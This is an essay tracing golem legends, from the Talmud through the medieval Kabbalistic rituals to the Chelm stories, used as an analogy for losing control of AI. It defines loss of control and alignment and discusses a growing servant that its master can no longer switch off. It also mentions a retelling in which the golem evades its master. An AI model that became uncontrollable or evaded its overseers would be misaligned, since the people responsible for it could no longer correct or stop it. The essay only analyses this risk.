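# The golem legends and the fear of losing control of artificial intelligence

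## What a golem is and how the story changed over time

A golem is an artificial creature of Jewish tradition, usually a man whom a learned and pious maker shapes from earth and brings to life with Hebrew letters or divine names. The best-known maker is the Maharal, Rabbi Judah Loew ben Bezalel of Prague, who died in 1609. In the legend, his golem chops wood and carries water until it runs wild and the rabbi has to turn it back into clay. Since the 1960s, writers on computing and artificial intelligence (AI) have used the golem to discuss machines that their makers might fail to control.

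In AI research, *loss of control* means that the people responsible for a system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people.

Definitions of loss of control differ on how severe it must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers any case in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) require that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this stricter definition because it singles out the catastrophic cases. A golem that wrecks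 a street before its master can stop it would meet the European definition but probably not the stricter one. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control to AI far below the level of superintelligence. Most golems, similarly, are strong but not especially clever.

### The word

The word *golem* occurs once in the Bible, in Psalm 139:16, where the speaker tells God, "Your eyes saw my golem." Translators usually render it as "my unformed limbs" or "my unshaped flesh". Peter Schäfer, in *The Golem in Berlin* (2016), takes the speaker to be Adam and the womb in the psalm to be the earth. In this reading, the golem is an embryo lying in the ground before God has finished it.

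The rabbis of the Talmud, the great compilation of Jewish law and legend, used the word *golem* for anything unformed or imperfect, and also for Adam. In one passage, which Hadran's *Sanhedrin 38* gives in Hebrew and English, Rabbi Yohanan bar Hanina divides the day of Adam's creation into twelve hours. God gathers the dust in the first hour and makes it into a golem in the second. The limbs stretch out in the third, and God casts a soul into the body in the fourth. A golem here is an early stage of the first human, when he has a body but no soul yet. By the sixth hour Adam is naming the animals, and by the twelfth he has sinned and left Eden.

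The Talmud also contains a short tale about a rabbi who makes a man. Later readers treat it as the first golem story, but its Aramaic word for the creature is *gavra*, which means "man". The Jewish Virtual Library's *Golem*, an encyclopedia entry mainly by Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, dates the change in the meaning of "golem" to the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. The Hasidei Ashkenaz, circles of Jewish pietists in Germany, were the first to use the word as the fixed name for a creature that people make.

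The new sense of the word kept something of the older one. In several texts, the golem has no intellectual soul and therefore cannot speak. Moses Cordovero, a sixteenth-century student of the Jewish mystical tradition called Kabbalah, thought that a human maker could give it "vitality" but not life, spirit or soul proper. Other authorities disagreed, and some golems in the legends do talk.

### Why letters could make a man

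In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates by speaking, as in "Let there be light". But in Genesis 2:7, God makes the first human in two stages, forming him out of dust and then breathing life into his nostrils. Moshe Idel, in *Golems and God* (2003), counts naming as a third stage. Idel also speculates that giving a name places the namer above the named, which would explain why Adam names the animals he is to rule.

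A human who wanted to imitate this act of creation could easily find dust and words, but breath would be harder to supply. *Sefer Yetzirah*, the "Book of Formation", seemed to offer a way round the problem because it describes creation through letters alone. The text is short and cryptic, and scholars disagree sharply about its date and place of origin. Stefanie Halpern, director of archives at the YIVO Institute for Jewish Research, gives the third or fourth century as the usual estimate in Jewish Renaissance (2021).

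*Sefer Yetzirah* describes creation through the numbers one to ten and the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. In the second chapter, in Sefaria's translation, God carves, hews, weighs, exchanges and combines the letters, and uses them to form the soul of every being that exists or ever will. God joins aleph, the first letter, with all the others and all the others with aleph, then does the same with bet and the rest of the alphabet. If the 22 letters are set around a circle, joining every possible pair takes 22 × 21 ÷ 2 = 231 lines, which the book calls "gates". Any Hebrew word traces a path along these lines from one letter to the next. On this account, someone who had mastered the combinations would know how God put the world together.

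Idel thinks the book suggests that person could do it too. It puts little weight on God's power and attributes creation to the technique of permuting letters, which it sets out without restricting who may use it. At the end, Abraham repeats the way God created the world, and Idel finds no suggestion there that Abraham is competing with God or doing anything forbidden.

*Sefer Yetzirah* contains no instructions for making a clay man. Most of it is speculation about the cosmos, as Scholem notes in the Jewish Virtual Library entry, but readers in medieval France and Germany took it as a guide to magic. In the Talmud, two rabbis study a work with the same or a similar title and create a calf. Scholars disagree about whether that work was the book we have today.

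### How a golem comes to life and how it ends

Modern retellings of the legend tend to combine several ways of bringing a golem to life, such as writing a word on its forehead and putting a slip of parchment in its mouth. These methods come from different periods and work differently.

The Talmud does not describe how the creature was made. The story ends when a rabbi tells it to return to its dust.

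In the medieval rituals, the makers recite combinations of letters and divine names over a figure of earth, and it rises. To make it sink back, they recite the same combinations in reverse order, which requires the same learning.

The word on the forehead is *emet*, "truth", spelled in Hebrew with the letters aleph, mem and tav. Erasing the aleph leaves *met*, "dead", and the golem dies. The rabbis of the Talmud called *emet* the seal of God, so the word suited a creature made in imitation of Adam. The device already appears in a midrash (a rabbinic retelling and expansion of scripture) in which the prophet Jeremiah and his son Ben Sira produce a man through study. Idel dates this midrash to between the eighth and eleventh centuries. Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem* translates a version from the end of the thirteenth century that combines two ways of destroying the creature. The creature tells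 its makers to reverse the letters, and they erase the aleph as well.

The *shem*, or "name", is a divine name, often written on a slip of parchment. Scholem connects it with stories about raising the dead, which were widespread in Italy from the tenth century. In these stories, someone puts a parchment bearing the name of God in a dead person's mouth or on the arm, and the body lives until someone removes it. The shem reached the Prague golem much later. In a tale that Leopold Weisel published in 1847, which Sefaria's *The Golem* gives in English, the rabbi puts the shem in the clay mouth to start his servant and takes it out each week before the Sabbath. Removing the shem is the closest thing in the legends to an off switch, because it needs no long recitation and the master can put the name back after the Sabbath.

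Storytellers soon mixed these devices. In the tales about Elijah, a sixteenth-century rabbi of Chelm in Poland, the golem wears an amulet with the word *emet* in one telling and has the name of God in its forehead in another.

### The versions in order

With the devices sorted out, the main versions fall into a sequence:

- **About the sixth century.** The Babylonian Talmud reaches roughly its present form. It includes the tale of the man who cannot speak.
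- **Eighth to thirteenth centuries.** The midrash about Jeremiah and Ben Sira is followed by the ritual texts of the Hasidei Ashkenaz, with their instructions for kneading the earth and reciting the letters.
- **Seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.** Stories circulate in writing about Elijah of Chelm, whose household servant grows bigger every day. Cathy Gelbin (2021), in *The Golem*, finds the template for most later versions in a letter by the Christian German poet Christoph Arnold, which appeared in print in 1674.
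- **From 1834.** The golem of the Maharal appears in print. The earliest known version is in a novel by Seligmann Kohn, according to Dekel and Gurley (2025), in *The Golem, the Ghost, and the Rose*.
- **1909.** Yudl Rosenberg, a rabbi in Warsaw, publishes a book in which the Maharal's golem protects the Jews of Prague from the blood libel, the false accusation that Jews commit ritual murder. As Leviant (2008), in *Golem Revival*, explains, Rosenberg passed the book off as an old manuscript by the Maharal's son-in-law.

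The golem became a dangerous servant only late in its history. For roughly a thousand years, the artificial man of Jewish tradition did no work and threatened nobody's life. Scholem finds no mention of a golem's practical benefits in the early sources, and Idel sees no emphasis on practical uses before the legends of the seventeenth century. Making one was a proof of learning or a religious experience. The creature in the midrash warns its makers of a religious danger, that people who see that two scholars can make a man may turn to the scholars and desert God. A writer on AI who invokes the golem that escaped its master's control is therefore drawing on an early modern story, even if its setting feels ancient.

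It is harder to say exactly when the golem became a servant. Scholem dates the first legends of a working golem among German Jews to the fifteenth century, and cites the scholar Joseph Solomon Delmedigo as saying that everyone told them by the seventeenth. According to Scholem, the golem became dangerous in the legends about Elijah of Chelm. But Elijah died in 1583, and Arnold's letter wasn't published until 1674.

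Gelbin doubts the common assumption that the modern tales grew out of an old Yiddish folk culture in eastern Europe. Gelbin calls that path "more than uncertain" because some of the formative accounts came from Christian German authors, and Jewish writers then reclaimed and reworked them. Delmedigo's remark suggests that Jews were telling servant stories of some kind before Arnold wrote, but it does not establish that the servants in them ran amok.

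Scholars also give different dates for the legend's move to Prague. Scholem thought that storytellers transferred the golem from Elijah to the Maharal in the second half of the eighteenth century. Leviant dates the legend's first appearance to the first third of the nineteenth, and points out that neither the Maharal nor any of his contemporaries or disciples mentions a golem in writing. Both dates could be right if people told the story in Prague for a few decades before anyone printed it. Either way, the Maharal had been dead for well over a century. According to the Jewish Museum Berlin's *Golem*, the Chelm story was just as popular as the Prague version through the nineteenth century, and the Prague version displaced it only around 1900.

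The golem became a protector of the Jews later still, although popular histories often put this role first. Even Schäfer, a specialist, presents defense against persecution as the golem's great practical purpose and housework as a misuse of it by the rabbi's wife. Judging by the dated texts, the servant came first, since the golem who fetched water was in print more than two centuries before Rosenberg's book. Leviant writes that before Rosenberg the golem did domestic tasks "and nothing more", and Scholem calls the link with ritual murder accusations entirely a modern literary invention. Leviant slightly overstates the case, because the golem already protects the Prague ghetto in a story that the Yiddish writer I. L. Peretz published in 1890, about twenty years before Rosenberg's book.

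## The Talmud's silent man and the medieval rituals

### Rava's man

The oldest story of an artificial man takes up a few lines of the Babylonian Talmud, at Sanhedrin 65b, where the rabbis are discussing forbidden magic. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 65* summarizes the two offenses they discuss, both punishable by stoning. One kind of sorcerer raises the dead, who speak from between his armpits. Another puts an animal's bone in his mouth, and the bone speaks.

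Rava, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, then says that the righteous could create a world if they wished. He bases this on Isaiah 59:2, where the prophet tells the people that their iniquities have separated them from God. Rava seems to reason that if sin separates people from God, a person without sin could do what God does. The story follows, apparently as evidence. In Posen Library's English translation, *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025), Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who talks to the man and gets no answer. Rabbi Zeira tells him, "You were created by one of our colleagues. Return to your dust!"

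It isn't clear from the story how Rava made the man, why he sent him to a colleague, or whether he minded losing him. The only hint of a method is in the Aramaic wording, *Rava bara gavra*, "Rava created a man". The first two words use the same three letters in a different order, and the third adds one letter to the front of the second. This may be only a pun, but it would have appealed to readers who thought that God made the world by rearranging letters.

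The man does no work and disobeys no one. When Rava sends him to Rabbi Zeira, he goes. He fails a test of speech, which shows Rabbi Zeira that he is artificial, but not that he is dangerous. A column in The Jewish Link (2025) jokes that he could not answer because Rava had not given him a large language model such as ChatGPT, which would presumably have let him pass.

Rabbi Zeira's word for "colleagues", *havrayya*, is ambiguous. Sefaria's *Robot* expands it to "one of the Sages" and adds that Rava used "forces of sanctity", which distinguishes his act from the sorcery on the rest of the page. Idel takes the *havrayya* to be magicians. If they are sages, Rabbi Zeira recognizes a colleague's feat and destroys it anyway, whereas if they are magicians, he is getting rid of a piece of magic. Either way, he destroys a man someone else made, with only a spoken command, and later rabbis had to consider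 whether this counted as killing.

Schäfer thinks the man's silence proves that he lacked the breath of life, which only God can give. The Maharal, who is credited with making a golem in much later legends, wrote a commentary on this passage. In Idel's translation, he explains that Rava did not have enough power to give the man a speaking soul because nobody can create his own equal, and he adds that even God could not create a second God.

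### The calf

Two other rabbis, Hanina and Oshaya, study *Sefer Yetzirah* every Sabbath eve. A calf comes into being each time, and they eat it.

Schäfer treats the calf as another failure. He thinks Hanina and Oshaya were trying to make a human being and got only a small animal, and that the whole passage makes fun of human fantasies of omnipotence. That is hard to reconcile with the story, in which they make the calf every week and never attempt a man. A little later in the tractate, a rabbi named Abaye uses them as a model of good conduct. In Sefaria's English translation, he distinguishes three cases. A person who performs real sorcery is liable to stoning. A conjurer who only deceives the eyes does something forbidden but is not punished. What Hanina and Oshaya did is permitted from the outset. Schäfer does have a point about scale, since Rava promised a world and the rabbis made only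 one mute man and calves to eat.

The calf is the only useful thing anyone makes in these stories, but in a medieval retelling it brings no benefit. In the early medieval midrash about Jeremiah and Ben Sira, Rava and Rabbi Zeira study *Sefer Yetzirah* together for three years until a calf appears. They slaughter it to celebrate finishing the book and immediately forget everything they have learned. They need another three years of study to relearn it.

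### Eleazar's instructions

The Jewish Review of Books' *Brave New Golems* calls the account of Rava's man "a one-off story" that hardly interested later rabbinic writers. But by the early thirteenth century, the Hasidei Ashkenaz had a detailed procedure for making a man. Eleazar of Worms, the movement's last major scholar, included one version in his commentary on *Sefer Yetzirah*.

In the translation on Sefaria, the makers first purify themselves and put on white clothes. Nobody may study the book alone. Eleazar supports this rule with several verses, including God's remark in Genesis that it is not good for man to be alone. He also finds support in the Bible's first letter, bet, which is the second letter of the Hebrew alphabet. The makers take earth from a place in the mountains that no one has ever plowed. They knead it with "living water" (water from a spring or stream) and shape it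 into a body, which Eleazar calls a golem.

The makers then recite letters for each limb of the body in turn, using the letter that *Sefer Yetzirah* assigns to it, and combine the letters of the alphabet through what Eleazar counts as 221 "gates". Another text from the Hasidei Ashkenaz gives the correct number, 231. The makers then repeat the combinations with each of the five vowels, always adding a letter from the four-letter name of God. All this must have taken a very long time. Schäfer calls the tables of permutations that the Hasidei Ashkenaz left behind "interminable".

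The limbs have letters of their own because Eleazar thought that the body, the year and the universe share one structure. A passage in Sefaria's *The Golem* sets out the scheme, which divides the 22 letters into groups of three, seven and twelve:

| Letters | In the universe | In the year | In the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | fire, air and water | cold, hot and temperate | head, middle and lower body |
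| 7 | planets | days of the week | openings of the face |
| 12 | constellations | months | limbs and organs |

Commenting on the passage, the historian David Shyovitz concludes that the golem is a world in miniature. For a reader like Eleazar, creating a man was the same act as creating a world, on a smaller scale. This helps explain why Rava's claim about creating a world leads straight into a story about creating a man.

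The makers undo the figure by reversing the ritual that created it. Scholem, in the Jewish Virtual Library entry, describes them walking around it "as in a dance" while they recite letters, and walking the other way when they recite the letters in reverse. In another source, they bury the figure in the soil first.

A mistake in the recitation could also injure the person reciting, though the golem itself did no harm. Abraham Abulafia, a Spanish Kabbalist who died around 1291, used letter combinations to bring on mystical experiences, and Idel considers these techniques identical to the ones for making a golem. Abulafia warned that if a person mispronounced the letter for a particular limb, that limb of his own body would shift out of place and change its form.

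Eleazar gives the golem no task in his instructions, though he had more reason than most to want a strong protector. During the persecutions of the crusading period, attackers murdered his wife, daughter and son and severely wounded him.

### What the ritual was for

Scholem saw the ritual as an ecstatic experience at the end of a long study of *Sefer Yetzirah*. The golem fell back into dust almost as soon as it rose because it had already served its purpose, which Scholem called "purely psychic" in a passage that the Jewish Review of Books quotes. The art historian Emily Bilski (2016), in *Jewish Mysticism*, agrees that the procedure mattered more to the mystics than anything a golem could do for them. The story of the forgotten calf fits this reading well, because the rabbis lose their knowledge when they treat what they have made as food.

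Idel accepts much of this but revises it in several ways. He opens his own book on the golem with a review of Scholem's work, which appears in Spanish in Siruela's *Extracto Golem*. He points out that Scholem was not quite consistent. In one place Scholem gave the ritual only a symbolic meaning, but in another he said its purpose was to bring the golem to life, which sounds more like magic. Idel reconciles the two by supposing that Scholem imagined a real clay body whose awakening happened only in the mystic's mind.

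Idel also prefers the word "technique" to "rite". Jewish law requires, or at least encourages, ordinary ritual, whereas nobody had to make a golem. The word "technique" also leaves open whether the makers expected a result, and Idel thinks at least some Kabbalists did. Isaac of Acre, writing around 1300, had no doubt that a master of letters and divine names could create heaven and earth. In Idel's view, mysticism and magic belonged together in such cases, because a mystic first came close to God and then wanted to use the power this gave him.

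Scholem and Idel also disagree about how old the technique is. Scholem thought that it and the new meaning of the word *golem* both first appeared in Eleazar's commentary. Idel finds several older traditions behind the medieval recipes and distrusts any attempt to identify a single origin.

Idel does agree with Scholem that practical uses came late, and he examined manuscripts that Scholem had not discussed. One apparent exception is the story that Solomon ibn Gabirol, an eleventh-century poet, made a woman to wait on him. When someone denounced him to the authorities, he took her apart and showed them the pieces of wood and the hinges. Sefaria's *The Golem* includes the story, but it comes from a book Delmedigo wrote in 1625. It is therefore poor evidence about the eleventh century, though good evidence of the stories people told in the seventeenth.

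### Jeremiah and Ben Sira

In one group of medieval texts, making a man is dangerous for a reason unrelated to mistakes in the recitation. The makers are the prophet Jeremiah and Ben Sira, a Jewish sage of the second century BCE whom medieval legend turned into Jeremiah's son. The fullest version is in an anonymous Kabbalistic treatise on the four-letter name of God, and Idel dates the treatise to the mid-thirteenth century.

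Jeremiah is studying *Sefer Yetzirah* by himself when a voice tells him to take a companion. He goes to his son, and they study together for three years. When they start to combine the alphabets, a man comes into being. He has a knife in his hand and the words "The LORD God is truth", from the biblical book of Jeremiah, on his forehead. He scrapes away the aleph of *emet* ("truth") with the knife, leaving *met* ("dead"). Jeremiah tears his clothes in horror and asks the man why he has done this.

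The man answers with a parable. An architect built many houses, cities and squares, and nobody could match his skill. Then two men talked him into teaching them the secrets of his trade. Once they had learned everything, they quarreled with him and set up as architects themselves. They charged six groats for work he had done for a thaler, a much larger coin, so people stopped honoring him and took their commissions to the newcomers. The man tells Jeremiah and his son that God made them in his image, and that now they have made a man as God did, people will say there is no God in the world except the two of them.

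Jeremiah asks how they can put this right. The man tells them to write the alphabets backwards on the earth they have scattered, and to concentrate on undoing the work as they write, instead of honoring or perfecting it. They do so, and he turns to dust and ashes in front of them. Jeremiah concludes that people should study these matters to understand the power of the Creator, but not put them into practice.

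The creature erases the aleph as a message to his makers. The erasure does not kill him, and he goes on to tell a parable and explain how to unmake him with the reversed alphabets. Jeremiah and Ben Sira have created an intelligent being without knowing how to get rid of him, and they manage to do so only because he wants to go. He erases the aleph without orders, so he is hardly a docile servant, but he doesn't rebel. Everything he does is meant to protect his makers, and God, from the consequences of his existence.

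### The danger in the parable

The creature's argument has five steps:

1. People honor God because he made them. In the older midrash, the people in the parable make the builder their king after seeing what he can do.
2. Human beings can learn God's craft. He made them in his image, and *Sefer Yetzirah* contains the method.
3. Two scholars have now used this method to make a man, as God made Adam.
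4. People give their honor to whoever is doing the work now, without asking where he learned it.
5. People will therefore turn to the two scholars and abandon God.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, a claim about the public. The conclusion doesn't require the creature to do harm or the scholars to want glory. Idel points out that in the older midrash the two men have no thought of competing with God, and the danger lies in how the masses will react.

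The thirteenth-century version makes this a little less clear. In the older parable, some people study the builder's profession and the public deserts him for them, but they do him no wrong. The later version adds a quarrel and price-cutting, which make the pupils look guilty. This doesn't fit Jeremiah and Ben Sira well, since they have quarreled with nobody and went to study together because a voice told them to.

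The argument also depends on the creature being capable. Rava's man, who could not speak, would not have persuaded anyone to worship Rava. The man whom Jeremiah and Ben Sira make is dangerous because he can reason, quote precedents and instruct two great scholars.

In a third version, from the circle of Judah the Pious, another leader of the Hasidei Ashkenaz, the creature says that God wrote *emet* on Adam's forehead too, and erased a letter when he wanted Adam to die. The creature asks his makers to do the same to him and never to create a man again, in case people go astray as they did in the generation of Enosh. Enosh was Adam's grandson, and rabbinic tradition places the beginning of idol worship in his time. Scholem saw a connection here with legends about idols that come to life through a divine name, though in this case the idol objects to its own worship.

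Scholem and Idel disagree about the words left on the forehead once the aleph is gone. Scholem read them as the sentence "God is dead" and thought of Nietzsche. The political philosopher Eric Voegelin built on this reading and argued that the magical act presupposes the murder of God. Idel objects that the biblical phrase can be a string of three divine names, with *emet* as the third, so it need not be a sentence. Besides, the first architect in the parable does not die. His customers neglect him, and only the creature dies.

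Idel's reading fits the parable better, since its God is forgotten rather than dead. But Jewish law requires a person who hears blasphemy to tear his clothes, and Jeremiah tears his as soon as he sees the altered words. Whoever added that detail may well have read the words as Scholem did.

Idel also suspects that the warning came from outside Judaism, because it contradicts the first part of the story, in which heaven encourages the two men to study the book. He traces it to a tale in *Nabatean Agriculture*, an Arabic work on farming and magic by the tenth-century author Ibn Wahshiyya. In the tale, a sorcerer makes a man with perfect limbs who can open and close his eyes but cannot talk or think. The man eats nothing and lives for a year. The king forbids the sorcerer to make another man, or an animal, in case this corrupts the faith of the masses, and tells him to do something that would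 benefit them instead. Idel cannot decide whether the Jewish author knew this tale or whether both drew on an older source. The worry about the masses in both stories suggests a link, but the Arabic tale has no parable and its artificial man does not speak, so the connection remains a conjecture.

### Imitating God or competing with him

Scholem described the maker of a golem as "in some sense competing with God's creation of Adam". Idel thinks this applies to only a small part of the Jewish material. His example of real competition is Simon Magus, a first-century magician. In an early Christian text, Simon boasts that he made a boy by turning air into water, water into blood and blood into flesh. He considers this nobler than God's work, because God had earth to start from and air is far more difficult. Afterwards he turned the boy back into air, but kept a picture of him in his bedroom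 as proof.

Simon attributes the feat to his own power, whereas the Jewish makers rely on letters that they did not invent and that God also uses. In the midrash, God looks into *Sefer Yetzirah* while he creates the world, like a builder consulting a plan. Abraham and Ben Sira later study the same book. Idel argues that this leaves much less room for conflict, since the scholars follow the same instructions as God and don't need to overpower anyone.

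The midrash does contain some fear of rivalry with God, though. When Abraham tries to study the book alone, a heavenly voice asks, "Are you trying to set yourself up as my equal?" The voice tells him to find a companion, and he goes to his teacher Shem, the son of Noah. This fear appears in the part of the text that permits the study, so Idel's foreign source cannot account for all of it. The voice's demand is modest, however. God created alone, so human beings must create with someone else, who in these stories is a teacher or a father.

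Some later Kabbalists dropped the fear. Nathan ben Sa'adyah Harar, a student of Abulafia, wrote that Rava "did not yet merit" the ability to give his man a speaking soul. Idel reads the "yet" as suggesting that a more perfect mystic could do it. Isaac of Acre, who was probably Nathan's student, held that most makers could draw down only an animal soul, which dies with the body. He believed that Jeremiah and Ben Sira had drawn down a soul capable of speech and thought, because their own souls were perfect. He treated their creature as a triumph and left out the warning. These writers thought a better golem showed that its maker had come closer to God.

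Other authors taught the ritual but forbade its use. A passage by Abulafia, or by someone very close to him, explains in detail how to create a man and then forbids the reader to do it. Like Jeremiah at the end of his story, the author allows study for understanding and teaching. Idel is struck by how much longer the instructions are than the prohibition.

In the parable, Jeremiah and Ben Sira's creature worried that he was too well made. In some of the later stories, by contrast, Idel observes that golems are physically dangerous because the maker and his creature are imperfect, and the threat is to the maker's life instead of God's honor.

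## The servant of Elijah of Chelm, who would not stop growing

The stories about Elijah of Chelm are the earliest known in which a golem works for its maker and then becomes a danger. Servant golems in earlier stories were harmless. LaGrandeur (2014), in *Ancient Definitions of Personhood and Difficult Social Precedents*, cites a sixteenth-century manuscript in which Samuel the Pious, the father of Judah the Pious, makes a mute golem that serves him as he travels through Germany and France. Culture.pl's *On The Trail of the Polish Golem* reports the historian Hillel Kieval's view that the golem became a threat as well as a laborer in the seventeenth century.

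Elijah was a real rabbi, though Leiman (2007) writes in *Did a Disciple of the Maharal Create a Golem?* that we know "precious little" about him. In 1564 he joined Solomon Luria and other distinguished rabbis in allowing an *agunah*, a woman still legally tied to an absent husband, to remarry. People called him a *ba'al shem*, or "master of the name", the title of a folk healer who worked with divine names. Pilgrims often visited his grave in Chelm until the Second World War. Wikipedia's *Golem* gives his dates as 1550–1583, but that would make him about fourteen when he ruled on the remarriage, so the birth year is probably too late.

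Several rabbinic reference works say Elijah was a pupil of the Maharal. Leiman traces this to confusion with another Elijah Ba'al Shem, Elijah Loanz of Worms, who did study with the Maharal but whom nobody credited with making a golem. The two men had different fathers, and their graves are in different cities. As far as anyone knows, Elijah of Chelm never visited Prague.

### Four accounts of one golem

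An anonymous Polish Kabbalist wrote the plainest account, which he had heard from "several respectable persons". Elijah's creature did hard work for him for a long time, with the word *emet* hanging from its neck. Elijah finally removed the word "for a certain reason", and the creature turned to dust. The Kabbalist doesn't mention the creature growing or any injury.

Some reference works say the Kabbalist wrote in about 1630–1650, and others say about 1730–1750. Wikipedia's *Golem* now gives the later date, based on a 2024 magazine article. The earlier date fits the text better, because the Kabbalist says that Elijah lived "close to our time", which makes sense fifty or sixty years after his death but hardly after 150. Idel also argues from the number of informants that the legend probably arose in the generation after Elijah died, which requires the early date. If the early date is right,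 the oldest account of Elijah's golem does not present it as dangerous, although the unexplained "reason" could have been something alarming.

In a letter of 1674, Christoph Arnold reports a story told by Polish Jews. Rabbi Elijah made a golem to do the housework and wrote *emet* on its forehead. It kept growing and getting stronger, and by the time the rabbi noticed, he could no longer reach its forehead to erase the aleph. He ordered the golem to take off his boots. When it bent down, he rubbed out the letter, and the clay fell on him and crushed him.

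Jacob Emden, a rabbi who died in 1776, was a descendant of Elijah and heard the story from his father. In the story, Elijah saw the golem growing and feared that it would destroy the universe. He pulled the divine name out of its forehead and the golem crumbled, but it scarred his face in the process. Wikipedia's *Golem* attributes the passage to an autobiography of 1748, but Leiman quotes it from Emden's legal writings. The 1748 book is a different work with a parallel passage.

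In one of his legal rulings, Emden's father, the prominent rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, mentions only that people said his ancestor Elijah had made a man. He doesn't say what became of the man. An essay in Sapir (2023) attributes a version of the growth story to this ruling, but the ruling doesn't contain one. The growing golem in the family tradition therefore comes from Emden's report of what he heard at home.

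The folklorist Jacob Grimm published a short note on the golem in 1808. In it, the Polish Jews fast and pray, shape a man from clay or loam, and speak God's explicit name over him. The golem cannot speak, but he understands orders reasonably well. He does the housework and may never leave the house alone. Grimm names neither Elijah nor Chelm. Dekel and Gurley (2013), in *How the Golem Came to Prague*, see this loss of names and places as a stage in the tale's history between the stories about particular rabbis and the version set in Prague.

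| Account | Work done | Reason for unmaking | Method | Harm to the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Kabbalist, probably 1630–1650 | Hard work over a long period | "A certain reason" | Takes *emet* from its neck | None mentioned |
| Arnold, 1674 | Housework | It keeps growing and getting stronger | Orders it to take off its boots, then erases the aleph | The clay crushes him |
| Emden, mid-eighteenth century | None mentioned | It keeps growing, and he fears for the universe | Pulls the divine name from its forehead | A scarred face |
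| Grimm, 1808 | Housework, never going out alone | It grows stronger than everyone in the house | Erases the aleph, in one case after the order about the boots | The clay crushes one careless owner |

Only three of the accounts have much value as independent evidence. Grimm's note has the same Polish Jews, boots and death as Arnold's letter, and almost certainly derives from it, directly or through another book. It is harder to tell how Emden's version relates to Arnold's. Both describe the servant's growth, but in Emden's, Elijah survives. Elijah's descendants may have known more than Arnold, a German poet repeating hearsay, or they may have preferred a story in which their ancestor was scarred to one in which he died under his own servant. Nothing known about Elijah's death shows which version is right.

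The servant's job is also less certain than modern summaries suggest. Emden doesn't mention any work. In his version, Elijah makes the golem, watches it grow and gets rid of it, so the danger doesn't depend on anything he asked it to do.

### How the letter gets out of reach

Grimm gives the clearest account of how owners normally deal with a golem. It grows every day, however small it is at first. Once the people in the house begin to fear it, they rub out the first letter on its forehead, and it collapses into clay without hurting anyone. The disaster happens to one man who carelessly lets his golem grow until he cannot reach its forehead.

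Neither Arnold nor Grimm says what the owner gained by waiting, but presumably a stronger servant does more work. Each day the golem becomes more useful and slightly harder to unmake, and one more day seems to make little difference. The golem behaves the same on the day its forehead passes out of reach as it did the day before, so an owner who waited for it to misbehave would get no warning.

Earlier makers did not have this problem. Rabbi Zeira's spoken command would have worked on a golem of any size, and in the Kabbalist's account the word hangs from the golem's neck, which is easier to reach than the forehead. Arnold's rabbi can still fully control the golem by voice, but he can end its life only by touch.

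The rabbi can still command the golem, so he uses an order to bring its forehead back within reach. He tells it to take off its boots, which a household servant has no reason to question, and it leans over him to obey. This part of the plan works, but he overlooks that the golem has become heavier as well as taller. If a body keeps its proportions, its weight increases with the cube of its height, so a golem that doubles in height weighs eight times as much. A solid clay figure the size of an ordinary man would weigh somewhat over 100 kilograms, and one twice as tall would weigh about a tonne.

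The rabbi could presumably have told the golem to lie down first. Neither storyteller considers this, perhaps because the story would then have no ending. The rabbi uses a trick to hide his purpose instead of ordering the golem to bend down and let him erase the letter, as though he suspected that it might not obey an order to let itself be destroyed. He has no evidence for this in the story, because he never tries the direct order.

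The accounts also differ about what makes a golem grow. In the passage that Sapir quotes, it grows larger and stronger "because of the Name", so the thing that keeps it alive also makes it dangerous. Scholem places the danger in the earth. In the Jewish Virtual Library entry, he describes what is new in these legends as the unrestrained power of the elements, which can bring destruction and havoc. LaGrandeur follows him in attributing the golem's strength to the soil it came from. On either explanation, removing the word or name ends both the golem and its growth. But if the Name causes the growth, no owner can keep a golem alive at a safe size.

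Emden's fear for the universe is reasonable enough if the golem's growth has no limit, though it can seem absurd beside Grimm's worry about the other people in the house. A creature that never stops growing will eventually be too big for the house, then the town, and finally everything else. Elijah acts while he can still reach the golem's forehead and is only scratched, but Arnold's rabbi acts later and dies.

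The golem's growth resembles that of a clay boy in a Slavic and Yiddish folktale. In a common Russian version, two aging parents whose children have grown up and moved away make a son out of clay and set him by the fire to dry. He comes to life and delights them, but he keeps growing. He eats their food, then their livestock and then the couple themselves, and rampages through the village until a quick-thinking goat smashes him. Unlike the clay boy, Arnold's golem eats nobody and does not harm the rabbi's household while it is alive.

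### Whether the golem ever disobeys

Wikipedia's *Golem* calls the golem of Chelm "enormous and uncooperative", but the accounts it quotes support "enormous" much better than "uncooperative". The Kabbalist's golem works hard for years, apparently without trouble. Arnold's does its housework and takes off its boots when told to, though it dies as a result. Grimm's understands and follows orders, and its owners fear its size and strength before it has done anything to them. None of the four writers describes the golem refusing an order.

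Only Emden's account might describe the golem resisting. In Leiman's translation, the golem injures Elijah while he is extracting the name. It may have been defending itself, or its very large body may have jerked or toppled as life left it. Emden doesn't say which, and Elijah had not ordered it to hold still. The golem harmed its maker in this account, but it would be a stretch to call that rebellion.

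The death in Arnold's letter is clearer. The rabbi has already stopped the golem when its lifeless body falls on him and kills him. *Out of Reach the Golem of Chelm*, a recent retelling for readers interested in AI alignment, makes the golem evasive, which the old versions do not. When the rabbi mentions the boots, the golem kneels with its back to him.

### Can a golem be one of ten?

Jewish law requires a quorum of ten, traditionally ten adult men, for certain prayers, including the Kaddish, a memorial prayer. In *Chakham Tzvi* 93, a responsum (a rabbi's written discussion of a legal question), Tzvi Ashkenazi asks whether a man made by means of *Sefer Yetzirah* could count toward the quorum. He has two such men in mind, the one made by Rava and the one that people attributed to Ashkenazi's ancestor in Chelm.

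The question may have seemed less fanciful to his readers than it does now. Elijah, the Gaon of Vilna (1720–1797), the most celebrated Talmudist of the eighteenth century, told a pupil that he had started to make a person before he was thirteen, but stopped because heaven sent him a sign that he was too young. He doesn't seem to have doubted that an older scholar could succeed.

Ashkenazi first considers the verse in Leviticus on which the rabbis based the quorum, in which God says, "I shall be sanctified within the children of Israel". An artificial man has no Israelite parents, so he would seem not to count toward the quorum.

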